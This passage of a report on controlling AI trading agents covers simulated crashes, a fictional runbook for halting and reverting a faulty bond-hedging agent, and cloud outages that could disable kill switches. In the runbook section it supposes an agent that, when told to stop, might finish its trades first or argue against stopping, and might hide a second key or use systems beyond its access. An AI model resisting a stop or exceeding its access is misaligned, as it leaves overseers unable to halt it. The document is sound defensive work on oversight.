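The results held up under most changes to the market and the agents. When Luna made live decisions in place of the recorded ones, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, the same as before. The main exception was timing. When each agent had its own decision interval, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash after false news in only 13% of runs, compared with 100% in the original set-up. Real agents don't share a clock, so the original figures probably overstate the danger from a group of that size. But with 600 agents, the market crashed in 97% of runs even when their timing varied.

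### Halting an agent or selling its position

A firm can respond to a breached loss limit by halting the agent or selling its holdings. The hard limits in the table halted the agent. Wang and Saxena also tested a stop-loss that sold each agent's shares at the same 3% loss. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half.

Under the simulation's settings, selling 300 shares in a calm market lowers the price by 12 cents. If 25 agents each sell 300 shares at the same moment, the price drops by $3. If it falls from $100 to $97, anyone who bought at $100 has a 3% loss, which triggers their stop-loss orders and adds to the selling. At $97, the traders who buy underpriced shares want only 240 shares a second, fewer than a single agent is selling. If all 400 agents sold at once, the price would fall by $48 in a calm market and by more in a volatile one.

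The automatic freeze did not prevent this, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. In the heavy-selling case, the price collapsed in all 150 runs even with the freeze on. A firm might reasonably exempt stop-loss orders from its kill switch because they reduce risk, but it could then have the same problem.

Halting can leave the firm with shares that are still losing value. To test this risk, the researchers lowered the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents drove the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value.

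This is good evidence against automatic selling by many agents, but weaker evidence that a firm should keep its shares. In the simulation, buyers always know what the share is worth and eventually bring the price back, whereas a real company may go bankrupt. A firm that trades with borrowed money may also have to sell, because its lender can demand more cash as the price falls.

A single firm with a small holding might do better to sell immediately, since its sale would barely affect the price. With only 100 DeepSeek agents in the simulation, false news caused a crash in 2% of runs. But a firm usually can't see how many other firms' agents hold the same share, or what their loss limits are. The safer default is for a loss limit to halt the agent automatically and alert a person, who can decide whether and how quickly to sell.

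### What the simulations leave out

The other traders in both experiments are very simple. In the TradeGauntlet simulator, the program replaces their orders every second, whatever the agent does. Real market makers might offer worse prices to an agent that trades erratically, or stop trading. A control that seems to cost little when orders are replaced every second could cost more in a real market, where an agent that misses a trade may not get another chance.

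The simulated prices are also less volatile than real ones. When Nandi and colleagues used prices from a day of Nasdaq trading in 2012, order patterns that had never raised an alert did so in 16 to 23 of 30 periods, depending on the share and the settings. A firm should be cautious about any alert rate it measures in simulation, because the rate could be much higher or lower with real prices.

Liquidity, meaning how easily a trader can buy or sell without moving the price, matters just as much in the other experiment. Wang and Saxena modelled a thinly traded share, and when they made the market deeper, it took more agents to cause a crash. A firm or regulator therefore could not use their figure of 400 agents as a danger level for a real share.

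The biggest omission from both experiments is the firm where a model would trade. The models could only reply with an order. They could not write a script, use an employee's login or pass a task to another agent, so the experiments don't show whether a stop would catch orders sent by those routes. The experiments also included no broker, order management system or staff who had to notice an alert. Every gate received correct information and worked immediately.

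A firm could fill part of this gap by running its own agents against its limits in a test environment and recording each attempted order, the reason for any rejection and the trades that followed. But the test environment needs the same settings as the live system. Otherwise, the tests would not reveal a control that engineers had switched off months earlier, as happened at Citigroup in 2021.

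## A runbook for stopping and reverting one trading agent

Even after a firm has tested its limits, its staff need to know what to do when an agent exceeds one. A runbook is a written and rehearsed sequence of actions, with a named person and a time limit for each. The runbook below covers one fictional incident at a fictional firm, from the first alert to the restart. The firm's figures and time limits are also invented.

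### An agent that sells too many futures

An asset manager owns £200 million of UK government bonds. The bonds lose about £100,000 when yields (the interest rates that bond prices imply) rise by 0.01 percentage points, and gain about the same when yields fall by that much.

An AI agent hedges half of this risk by selling bond futures, which are contracts to deliver bonds later at a price fixed now. Each contract sold gains about £100 when yields rise by 0.01 points, so the agent aims to have 500 contracts sold. Its mandate allows 400 to 600. Monitoring software sends an alert above 600, but the hard block is at 1,000 because the risk team did not want to prevent a larger hedge in a crisis.

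Every two minutes the agent reads a file of the firm's positions and adjusts the hedge, in orders of up to 50 contracts. It runs on a language model hosted by an outside supplier, which updates the model on Tuesday night. The file marks sold contracts with a minus sign. At 10 a.m. on Wednesday the new version misreads "-500" as 500 contracts bought, saves this error to its memory and begins to sell. Each sale makes the imaginary purchase look bigger, so the agent keeps selling. By 10.04 it has sold another 150 contracts, bringing the total sold to 650, and the alert appears.

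The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' concern, at a meeting on 9 February, about how little control firms may have over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice. The Bank and the FCA chair the consortium, whose members come from banks, technology companies and academia.

### The ten steps

| Step | Owner | Time limit after the alert | How it can fail |
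|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alert | Duty trader | 1 minute | The trader asks the agent for its position and believes the answer |
| Restrict the agent | Duty trader; automatic if nobody responds | 1 minute | The restriction permits the harmful orders |
| Block new orders and cancel waiting ones | Duty trader or risk officer | 3 minutes | The exchange fills an order before the cancellation arrives |
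| Revoke credentials | Security engineer | 10 minutes | The agent has another copy of a key, or the firm needs the same key for something else |
| Count open positions | Operations manager | 15 minutes | The firm's own records lack the latest trades |
| Hand the positions to a person or simpler system | Head of bond trading | 20 minutes | The simpler system depends on data from the agent |
| Preserve the logs | Engineer responsible for the agent | 30 minutes, and before any restart | A restart wipes the agent's memory |
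| Revert the agent | Engineer responsible for the agent | Same afternoon, in a test environment | The supplier has withdrawn the old version |
| Reconcile with the broker and the exchange | Operations manager | End of the trading day | Two missing trades offset each other, so the totals agree |
| Authorise the restart | Head of risk | Five working days; without a decision, the agent stays off | Traders press for a restart before anyone has found the cause |

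Every owner needs a deputy, since the incident may happen while the owner is on holiday.

### From the alert to the stop

The duty trader has one minute to decide whether the alert is real. The broker's screen shows 650 contracts sold and the mandate allows 600, which is enough to confirm it. The trader does not need to know why it happened and should not ask the agent, which would wrongly reply that the firm has bought 650 contracts and urgently needs to sell.

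At 10.05 the trader restricts the agent to orders that reduce the firm's risk. This restriction fails here, although it suits most agents. With 650 contracts sold, the firm still loses a net £35,000 when yields rise by 0.01 points. Selling another 50 would cut that loss to £30,000, so the control allows the sale as risk-reducing. It would keep allowing sales until the agent had sold 1,000 contracts and hedged the whole portfolio. The restriction should have allowed only orders that move the position back towards 500.

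At 10.06 the agent sends another order for 50 contracts. The exchange fills 20 at once and the other 30 wait. Under the runbook, the trader must go straight to a stop if the position moves further from its target after a restriction, so the trader uses the kill switch at 10.07. The switch rejects all new orders from the agent's login and sends the exchange a request to cancel the 30 waiting contracts. Ten of them trade before the request arrives. The agent has now sold 680 contracts, 180 more than its target.

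The risk officer can use the switch too, in case the trader hesitates. The FCA expects control functions such as risk and compliance to have the authority to intervene, according to Mondaq.

Once the exchange has confirmed the cancellation, the security engineer revokes the agent's keys for the broker, the position file and the machine where it runs code. The engineer then tries each old key to confirm that it fails. This test is stronger evidence than a list of revoked keys, because the agent may have stored a second key in a script.

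### Why the stop must work outside the agent

Suppose the trader had typed "stop trading" into the agent's chat window instead. The agent reads messages only when it starts a review, so nothing would happen for up to two minutes. The model would then interpret the instruction using the same false premise that caused the bad trades, that the firm has a large unprotected position. It might finish the hedge before stopping, or reply with a persuasive warning against stopping now.

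The kill switch avoids this problem because it only checks which login sent an order. It works just as well if the agent has read a document containing hidden malicious instructions. Agents can also overstep their authority without an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that agents without strict access controls have got into sensitive systems even while pursuing legitimate aims.

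The agent can still be useful after the block is in place. The trader could ask it to list its unfinished tasks, provided that someone checks the list and no runbook step depends on it.

The agent's speed affects which steps a person can carry out. Members of the Bank of England's consortium discussed how AI agents may shorten decision times in ways that challenge escalation procedures, kill switches and circuit breakers. The fictional agent acts every two minutes, which gives a person time to respond. If it acted every two seconds, it could reach the hard block 14 seconds after the alert, so the first three steps would have to be automatic.

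### When a kill switch disables something the firm needs

Some members of the consortium questioned whether a kill switch could unintentionally disrupt a critical function, for example by impeding payments across the financial system when it shuts off a system. This concern applies even to a single agent, though the minutes cite no case of it happening and the views are those of individual members, not Bank policy.

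The firm's hedge, for instance, has to change whenever its bond holdings do. Suppose a portfolio manager sells half of the bonds at 11 a.m. and nobody has taken over from the agent. The remaining bonds lose £50,000 when yields rise by 0.01 points, but the 680 futures contracts gain £68,000. The firm would now lose money if bond prices rose, although it meant to own bonds and hedge only half of the risk.

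Revoking credentials can do more damage if the agent's login also approves margin payments. Margin is cash that futures traders have to pay, usually every day, to cover losses on their positions. Without the login, the firm could miss a payment, and the broker might then close the entire hedge. The firm can avoid this by recording in its inventory of agents everything each login does, and by giving payments their own login.

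A narrow switch is less likely to disable something important, but more likely to leave the agent another way to trade. The firm could therefore start with a switch for the agent's login and keep one for the whole futures account in reserve. Before using the second switch, the firm needs to know how it would hedge and pay margin without that account.

### Counting the contracts and taking over the hedge

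At 10.15 the firm's system shows 670 contracts sold. The kill switch had closed the connection that carried trade reports from the exchange, so the report of the last ten never arrived. The operations manager calls the broker, whose figure is 680, and the firm uses that number.

The head of bond trading takes over by 10.24. A simple program calculates the correct hedge by dividing £50,000, which is half of the bonds' sensitivity, by the £100 that each contract offsets. The result is 500 contracts, so the firm has to buy back 180. The head of trading spreads the purchases over an hour, using a separate login that the switch did not block. If yields fall by 0.02 points before the purchases begin, the 180 surplus contracts will cost the firm £36,000.

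Meanwhile, the engineer copies the agent's prompt, memory, model version, input files, tool requests and orders. One consortium member suggested that tracking a language model's reasoning could help people assess how its decisions evolved. The saved inputs are probably more reliable evidence, because the engineer can test them. The engineer gives the new version the 10 a.m. position file 50 times, with an empty memory each time, and it overlooks the minus sign in 31 runs. A single test with this file before the update went live would have had a 38% chance of missing the error.

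### Why reverting is hard

Reverting the agent does not undo its trades. If the engineer had restored Tuesday's model at 10.15, the firm would still have sold 180 contracts too many. The old model might well have read the file correctly and bought them back, but it would have done so within about eight minutes, regardless of whether the market could absorb the purchases. If the firm had oversold by much more, those purchases could have pushed the price up and increased the loss.

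The agent's memory also has to be reverted, because it still contains the note that the firm has bought futures, and the old model might rely on the note instead of the file. Wiping the memory would remove the note, but also useful information, such as a message that the portfolio manager plans to sell bonds on Friday. The engineer has to restore a copy from before the update, then add back any valid entries made since. This requires the firm to save copies of the memory as well as the model's version number.

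The old model may also no longer exist. A firm can keep old versions of a model it runs on its own servers, but if a supplier hosts the model, the supplier decides how long each version stays available. The FCA found that one firm had to redesign its product after the underlying model was retired, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FCA suggests that firms consider stronger contractual rights to notice of model updates, as Mondaq notes. Notice would have let the asset manager test the update before Wednesday, but keeping the old version available requires a contract that guarantees access to it for a set period.

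Some firms may prefer to keep a second supplier's model ready, which reduces their dependence on one company. The FCA gives an example of a firm that designed its service this way. But the second model could misread the file in a different way, so the firm would have to test it as thoroughly as the first. For a hedge this simple, a formula that anyone can check is a better fallback than another language model.

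Reverting can itself make things worse. Knight Capital spread a fault to seven more servers when it removed new code. The engineer in the fictional firm therefore reverts the agent in a test environment first, while a person runs the hedge.

That person needs to know how to manage the hedge without the agent. If the agent has managed it for two years, the head of trading may not have calculated a hedge by hand since, and newer traders may never have done so. They may not remember which bonds need special treatment or whom to call at the broker. The firm will not notice this loss of skill while the agent works, but it can check by having a trader manage the hedge without the agent for one day each quarter. If the trader takes 90 minutes to produce the first correct figure, the runbook's 20-minute limit is unrealistic, and the firm should either train its staff or allow more time.

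### Reconciling and restarting

By the end of the day, the operations manager compares the firm's records with those of the broker and the exchange, trade by trade, because comparing totals can miss errors. The firm's records lack a sale of ten contracts, and if they also lacked a purchase of ten, the totals would match. But the two trades probably took place at different prices, so the firm's profit and its reports to regulators would still be wrong.

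The head of risk decides whether to restart the agent, because the traders want it back and the engineer may be too confident in the repair. National Law Review recommends making a named senior manager responsible for each use of AI. In this incident, the engineer adds a short conventional program that converts "-500" into "500 contracts sold" before it reaches the model. The firm also lowers the hard block from 1,000 contracts to 600, with a procedure for raising it in a crisis.

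The engineer then runs the repaired agent 300 times without an error. An agent that made the mistake in 1% of its reviews would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test. At 240 reviews in an eight-hour day, that error rate would mean two or three mistakes a day. The firm can't rule this out by testing alone, so the lower hard block matters more than the 300 clean runs.

The head of risk approves a restart the following Tuesday, with orders of at most five contracts and a trader's approval for each. After two weeks without a problem, the firm removes the approval requirement but keeps the new block.

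### What the FCA observed in October 2026

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published observations on how firms use AI, with 20 short case studies. The observations create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), and the FCA plans to update them as the technology changes. But in a speech that day (summarised by Legal 500), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, insisted that firms must stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure.

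Some firms accepted vendors' assurances without testing them, and others built products around a single model with no alternative or exit plan. Some deployed AI tools before deciding who was accountable, so staff had no clear way to escalate risks when they emerged. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) lists good practices that include stress testing before deployment, contingency arrangements and a map of the firm's dependencies on AI.

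The FCA also warned that manual review can give firms false comfort while the underlying problem remains. A trader who has to approve each order, as in the restart above, could start doing so as automatically as the overrides at Citigroup. According to Mondaq, if a person repeatedly has to step in, the firm should consider changing the model or how the firm uses it.

These observations are only indirect evidence about trading. Much of the publication concerns how firms treat consumers, and it draws partly on AI Live Testing, a programme in which firms test AI systems with the regulator's support. The FCA (2026) listed several uses for the programme's second group of firms, including payments by AI agents, credit score insights and checks for money laundering, but no trading agents. The advice to test vendors' claims and keep a fallback still applies, because an agent that hedges bonds can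 lose access to its model just as a chatbot can.

The FCA said in separate guidance on AI agents on 24 November that firms must understand the controls they need "in real time and in stress situations", according to Infosecurity Magazine. A firm could hardly demonstrate this understanding with a runbook it had never tested.

### Three ways to rehearse

In a desk exercise, the people named in the runbook talk through an incident together as someone reads out each development. In a test on a copy, engineers duplicate the trading system, connect the duplicate to a simulated exchange and deliberately introduce a fault. A live drill means stopping the real agent during trading hours.

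| Rehearsal | What a pass proves | What it assumes to be working |
|---|---|---|
| Desk exercise | Staff know their roles, the order of the steps and whom to call | The kill switch, the keys, the monitoring and the fallback program |
| Test in a copy | The software detects this fault, blocks the agent's orders and cancels them | The match between the copy and the live system; the broker and exchange; the staff |
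| Live drill | The real switch, logins and connections worked that day, and staff took over in time | The agent itself; the market; the broker, the model supplier and the phones |

A desk exercise is easy to run and might reveal that the only person with the broker's emergency number is on leave. It would probably miss the fault in the restriction, because somebody would say "I restrict the agent" and everyone would move on to the next step. The exercise is more useful if the person running it asks participants to open the actual screen and show what they would press.

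Desk exercises are also more useful when they include other organisations. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, described a simulation in November 2026 in which many plans that organisations had designed in isolation "fell apart when put into practice", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FCA Chief Warns UK Financial Sector Not Ready for Cyber Crisis*. That exercise concerned national resilience, a much larger problem than one faulty agent. But the asset manager's runbook also depends on outsiders, so the firm could at least invite its broker and its model supplier.

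A test in a copy would have exposed the faulty restriction within minutes, if someone had thought to make the agent sell too much. Engineers can repeat such a test hundreds of times and try faults too dangerous to create in a real market. The Financial Stability Board's June draft recommends including AI scenarios in firms' tests of cyber and technology risks. A hosted model that changes overnight would be a good scenario.

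But the copy might not reveal the missing trade reports. If the simulated exchange sends its reports through a separate connection, they will arrive even after the kill switch closes the trading connection. The firm would pass the test but still have the wrong position in a real incident.

Only a live drill uses the real connections, but it could lose money. The firm can reduce the risk by choosing a quiet day, warning the broker and having the agent place an order for one contract at a price where it is unlikely to trade. Staff then block the agent, cancel the order, revoke the keys and manage the hedge by hand until the market closes. Staff will probably respond faster to an announced drill than to a real incident, so the firm should sometimes tell only the broker and a few senior staff in advance.

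A few successful drills do not show that the procedure is reliable. A procedure that fails one time in three still has about a 20% chance of passing all four drills in a year of quarterly drills. Drills also normally stop a healthy agent in a calm market, so they don't test whether staff would recognise a fault or could buy back 180 contracts while prices were moving quickly. If the firm postpones a drill whenever its broker or cloud provider has a problem, the drills won't test whether the runbook works without them.

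## Cloud and model-provider outages: what one firm's test cannot show

Several outages in 2025 and 2026 hit many firms at once. Ordinary drills leave out this kind of outage. No trading agent caused them, but they matter here because a kill switch is software and may run on the same provider as the agent it is supposed to stop.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in its Northern Virginia region, a group of data centres, disrupted customers for about 14 and a half hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the fault began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use to track their own work.

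A program connecting to DynamoDB first looks up the service's network address in the domain name system, the internet's directory. AWS ran three copies of the program that automatically updates these addresses, in case one failed. At 11.48 p.m. Pacific time, two of the copies interfered with each other. One that had fallen far behind replaced the newest list of addresses with an old one, and another, which was clearing out old lists, deleted it. This left DynamoDB with no address, and the automation could not repair the empty entry.

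Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2.25 a.m., but customers could not reliably start new servers until 1.50 p.m. The system that manages AWS's servers had lost track of many of them. It became overloaded when it tried to reclaim them all at once, and AWS had no established procedure for that situation. Meanwhile, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service until engineers switched off that function.

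Servers that were already running stayed healthy. But from 11.51 p.m. to 1.25 a.m. many customers had trouble signing in to the AWS console, the website they use to control their servers, including some who were trying to manage servers in other regions. In London this was 7.51 to 9.25 a.m., which included the first 85 minutes of share trading. An agent could have kept trading from a healthy server while the engineer responsible for shutting that server down could not log in.

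The engineer might not have been able to ask AWS for help either, because customers could not open support cases until 2.40 a.m. The support site had moved to another region, as AWS intended, and was designed to bypass the system that holds account details if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid information, and the site locked out legitimate customers. A firm that tests its kill switch only by disconnecting components would miss this kind of failure, so it should also test how the switch handles invalid data.

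AWS's report lists the services that failed but does not name the banks or trading firms that used them. It is good evidence of how people can lose control of a running system, but it does not show that any trading firm lost control of one.

### CME, November 2025

CME Group runs one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges from a data centre near Chicago owned by CyrusOne. The public account of the outage there comes mainly from the two companies' statements and press reports. According to *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), a Bloomberg article republished by Energy Connects, staff and contractors did not follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. The cooling system overloaded and the temperature rose, although the building never lost power. CME says the first repair attempts made the problem worse, and several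 chillers eventually failed.

CyrusOne first told clients about a problem at 4.19 a.m. Chicago time on 27 November, according to a confidential report described in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). More than 16 hours later, at 8.41 p.m., CME emailed clients that its futures and options markets had halted (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). Those markets reopened at 7.30 the next morning, almost 11 hours after the email.

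The halt covered contracts on shares, bonds, currencies, gold and oil. Some brokers lost the prices they relied on and quoted clients prices from their own data, according to *CME to Resume Trading, but the Outage Left Brokers ‘Flying Blind’* (Chepkova, 2025). The trade publication Risk.net reported in *Chicago data centre outage forced clearers to turn away clients* that financial firms with their own servers in the building also went offline and banks turned away trading and clearing business. The markets reopened in stages, and Finance News Network's *CME resumes trading after data-center cooling failure halts global futures markets* reports continued delays in contracts linked to US government bonds.

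CME Group's *Operational Resilience* describes primary and backup data centres in separate places, and the company's recovery plan called for a move to a site near New York. CME decided not to move because its information suggested the outage would be short. A backup is of little use if staff wait until an outage is clearly serious before switching, so a firm's runbook should set a time limit, perhaps 15 minutes, after which they switch however soon they expect the main system to return.

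The halt would have stopped a faulty agent's orders in these markets more thoroughly than a kill switch, but it would also have prevented the agent's firm from closing its position. A firm that had sold 180 futures contracts too many would have had to wait until morning to buy them back, whatever happened to the price of the bonds in the meantime.

CyrusOne added backup cooling after the outage, according to Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025). More equipment helps only if one mistake cannot disable all of it. In a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Global Futures Reopen After CME Suffers Data Center Cooling Failure*, CyrusOne described a failure "affecting multiple cooling units". Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail at once because they depend on the same thing, in this case a maintenance procedure.

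### Google, Microsoft and a withdrawn model in 2026

Just after 7 a.m. London time on 20 October 2026, a power failure hit one of the three zones in Google Cloud's London region. Cloud providers divide regions into separate zones so that customers can keep working when one fails. Most services recovered after about six hours, according to Khaleej Times' *UK power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupts Revolut banking* (2026), although ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* puts the length of the outage at about eight.

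Customers of the digital bank Revolut could not withdraw cash or make transfers, and customers of Lloyds, Halifax, Bank of Scotland and HSBC also reported problems. The press accounts do not mention any effect on trading, but the technical details are useful for designing a kill switch. Some services elsewhere in the London region also produced errors, according to IBTimes UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?* (2026), so a kill switch in another zone might have failed too. Cloud customers also had difficulty starting new workloads, as they had at AWS a year earlier. A fallback system should therefore be running before an outage, because the firm may be unable to start it during one.

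Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft and Google in November 2026 as a reason for financial firms not to rely on a single provider of critical software. In the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), its Financial Policy Committee writes that advances in AI are deepening the connections between financial firms through common technologies and providers.

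A firm can also lose its model while every data centre is working. In 2026, the suspension of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's language models, cut off many users at once. A firm whose agent depends on a suspended model can't count on it returning within hours, so the firm may have to switch to another model and repeat its tests at the same time as every other customer.

The more dangerous case is when a firm uses one supplier's model to trade and another's to monitor the trading. If the second supplier withdraws its model, the agent keeps trading unmonitored. The firm can guard against this by rejecting the agent's new orders whenever the monitor stops responding.

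### How an outage disables a kill switch

A kill switch looks like one button, but pressing it may require several services that the firm rents from outside.

| Part of the stop | What an outage could do | What might still work |
|---|---|---|
| Control panel | Staff cannot open the page with the switch | A phone call to the broker; the exchange's own cancellation service |
| Identity service | Staff cannot log in or revoke the agent's keys | An emergency login that a separate system checks |
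| Alerts | The agent crosses a threshold and nobody hears about it | A limit that blocks orders automatically |
| Position records | Staff stop the agent but do not know what it holds | The broker's figures |
| Fallback model | Staff stop the agent but have nothing to replace it | A simple formula on a computer in the office |

The runbook's fictional bond-hedging agent misread its position and sold 50 futures contracts every two minutes. If its duty trader had been locked out of the kill switch for 94 minutes, as some AWS customers were locked out of the console, the agent could have sold another 2,350 contracts after the first alert. The firm's hard block would have prevented most of this by stopping the agent at 1,000 contracts, 14 minutes after the alert. The firm would still have had 500 contracts too many, compared with 180 when the switch worked. If yields had then fallen by 0.02 percentage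 points, it would have lost £100,000 instead of £36,000.

With the lower hard block of 600 contracts, which the firm adopted after the incident, the same outage would have cost £20,000. All of this assumes the hard block was running somewhere the outage didn't reach, such as the broker's own system.

### The common-cause calculation

Suppose 20 firms each have a kill switch that fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more switches are down at the same moment is:

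**P(5 or more) = sum over k from 5 to 20 of C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20 − k) ≈ 0.0000014**

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k firms out of 20. The result is about 1.4 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the 15,504 ways to choose five firms.

Now suppose that ten of the firms run their switches on one cloud provider, whose outages disable all ten switches 0.1% of the time. The chance that at least five switches are down together rises roughly 700-fold, to about 1,000 in a million. But the failure rate of each of the ten switches rises only from 1% to about 1.1%, because each works 99% × 99.9% of the time.

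Spreading the ten firms over two similar providers, five on each, has a surprising effect.

| Arrangement | Five or more switches down | Ten or more switches down |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 independent | 1.4 in a million | Practically never |
| Ten firms share one provider | About 1,000 in a million | About 1,000 in a million |
| Five firms on each of two providers | About 2,000 in a million | About 1 in a million |

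Five switches fail together twice as often, because either provider can cause the failure, but ten fail together about a thousand times less often. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many uncontrolled firms the market can withstand.

The 0.1% is an assumption. It equals just under nine hours a year, about as long as the outages above, but an outage will not disable every kill switch for its full length. AWS's customers had trouble signing in for about an hour and a half. If that happened once a year, the rate would be closer to 0.02%, and a joint failure of five or more switches would still be about 150 times more likely than with independent switches.

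A broken kill switch does no harm unless an agent also needs stopping. If the provider is down 0.1% of the time and an agent independently needs stopping 0.1% of the time, the two will coincide one millionth of the time. But outages can cause faults. At Citigroup in 2022, a screen displayed a misleading total because a price feed was down. If 5% of agents malfunctioned whenever the provider failed, an agent would be faulty while its kill switch was disabled 50 millionths of the time.

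### Why one firm's tests would not reveal it

One of the ten firms could test its switch every trading day and never notice the problem. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 80,000 tests to distinguish a failure rate of 1.1% from one of 1%, which would take more than 300 years. Even then, the firm would not know that the other nine switches had failed at the same moments as its own, because that information is in the other firms' records.

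A firm can learn more by cutting off its cloud provider in a test environment and then trying to stop the agent. This would show whether the switch depends on the provider, and every firm with a trading agent should probably do it. But the test leaves everyone else's systems working. Suppose the firm's fallback is to phone its broker, where four people can each cancel a client's orders in three minutes. In a test, the firm is the only caller, so its orders are cancelled in three minutes. In a real outage, if 20 clients call at once, the last four wait 15 minutes for their orders to be cancelled.

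The firm may also be unaware of the dependence because it lies further down the supply chain. ITPro reports that after the Google outage, Scott Dawson, chief executive of the payments company DECTA UK, asked how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one. A firm has a contract only with its direct supplier, which may not say where its own suppliers run their systems.

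### How few providers there are

In the foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026), the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, writes that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers", along with rising cyber threats, amplifies operational risk for private firms and public authorities. This is a general judgement about the economy, and a regulator cannot learn from it how many trading firms have their kill switches on the same cloud.

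Other evidence supports this but does not prove it. Khaleej Times reports that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told AFP that only Google, Microsoft and Amazon can handle the amounts of data that UK businesses need. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reports that the EU designated 19 technology firms as critical to its financial sector in November 2025, and the list includes the cloud businesses of the same three companies.

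*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) leads with the most widely quoted UK figure, that 53% of highly material AI systems in the Bank of England and FCA survey came from third parties. This figure measures how much firms buy in, but not how many suppliers they buy from. The danger of a joint failure would be very different with two suppliers than with two hundred. To measure that danger, a regulator would have to ask each firm which provider is behind each part of its kill switch, including the login and the alerts, and then compare the answers.

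### Second providers

A firm can add a second provider as a backup, but the benefit shrinks quickly if the two are connected. If each provider independently disables the firm's switch 0.1% of the time, both will disable it at once only one-millionth of the time. If an outage at the first provider has a one-in-ten chance of also disabling the second, the switch will be unavailable about one ten-thousandth of the time, or 100 times as often. A second provider that relies entirely on the first to check logins adds no protection.

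Form3, a company that supplies payment technology to banks, runs on several clouds at the same time, a design it calls "active-active". Its chief legal officer says this is meant to keep payments moving when one cloud fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. With this design, nobody has to start new servers during an outage or decide whether the outage is serious enough to switch, which were both problems in the outages above. But it costs more, and the two copies must be kept in sync. If one copy of a kill switch has blocked an agent and the other has not received the block, the agent's orders could still go out through the second. The simplest rule is to let an order through only if both copies allow it, but then a fault in either copy would stop a healthy agent.

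### Stops that do not need the provider

A kill switch is a small piece of software, so keeping a separate one costs a firm less than duplicating its whole trading system. Regulators already encourage something similar for banks' most important services. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England called for "bare metal" recovery options, which are systems entirely independent of a bank's main technology that can take over if it fails. She was talking about recovery from cyberattacks, but the same independence would help in an ordinary outage.

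For a trading agent, this could be one computer with its own internet connection, its own login and a direct link to the broker's cancellation service. It should not use the firm's normal identity service, because that may be what has failed. The separate login needs protection, since anyone who stole it could halt the firm's trading. The firm also needs to use the computer regularly, perhaps in every second drill, or an expired password may go unnoticed until an emergency.

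Another option does not require anyone to log in. The control panel can send a signal every few seconds to the gateway that passes the agent's orders to the market, and the gateway can reject new orders when the signal stops. This would have worked even during the AWS sign-in failure, provided that the gateway was outside AWS. But a brief network fault would also stop a healthy agent, and someone would then have to manage its positions. Automatic protection can make an outage worse, as it did when AWS's health checks removed working equipment. If many firms used this design and shared a provider, their agents would all stop together, which may disrupt the market.

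A fixed position limit at the broker does less but is probably more reliable. If the firm's systems fail, it caps the size of the positions the agent can take until somebody regains control, though it does not stop the agent.

### Joint exercises

Some weaknesses will appear only if many firms practise together. The Bank of England, the Treasury and the major banks reportedly did so in October 2026, in an exercise called SIMEX 26 that simulated the failure of a US-based cloud provider. The available account, *Bank of England SIMEX 26 War-Game Reveals UK Financial System Fragility*, comes from the news aggregator Head Topics and calls for some caution. The scenario centred on payments, and much of the account describes the empty supermarket shelves and falling pound imagined in it. The banks' actual performance has not been disclosed.

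Finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the G7 countries also simulated a large cyberattack together on 18 May 2026, according to HM Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). The exercise tested how authorities coordinate and communicate, which is useful in any crisis, but it would not show whether a broker could cancel orders for 20 clients at once.

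An exercise for trading agents could be much smaller. One broker and its 20 largest clients could treat a named cloud provider as down for an hour on a Saturday, connect to a simulated exchange and each try to stop one agent. The organisers would record how long each stop took and which firms' backups depended on the missing provider. Firms may be reluctant to reveal weaknesses to competitors, so the results might have to go only to the regulator.

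### The UK regime for critical third parties

A single firm cannot inspect a large cloud provider closely and has little power to make it change its design. In 2021, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee concluded that, without more direct oversight, growing reliance on a few providers could increase risks to financial stability (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament responded in 2023 with a law that lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party". The Bank, the PRA and the FCA then oversee the services that supplier provides to the financial sector.

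The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover companies in the AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle groups. The regulators can gather information from them, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The providers must also keep regulators and client firms informed during major incidents.

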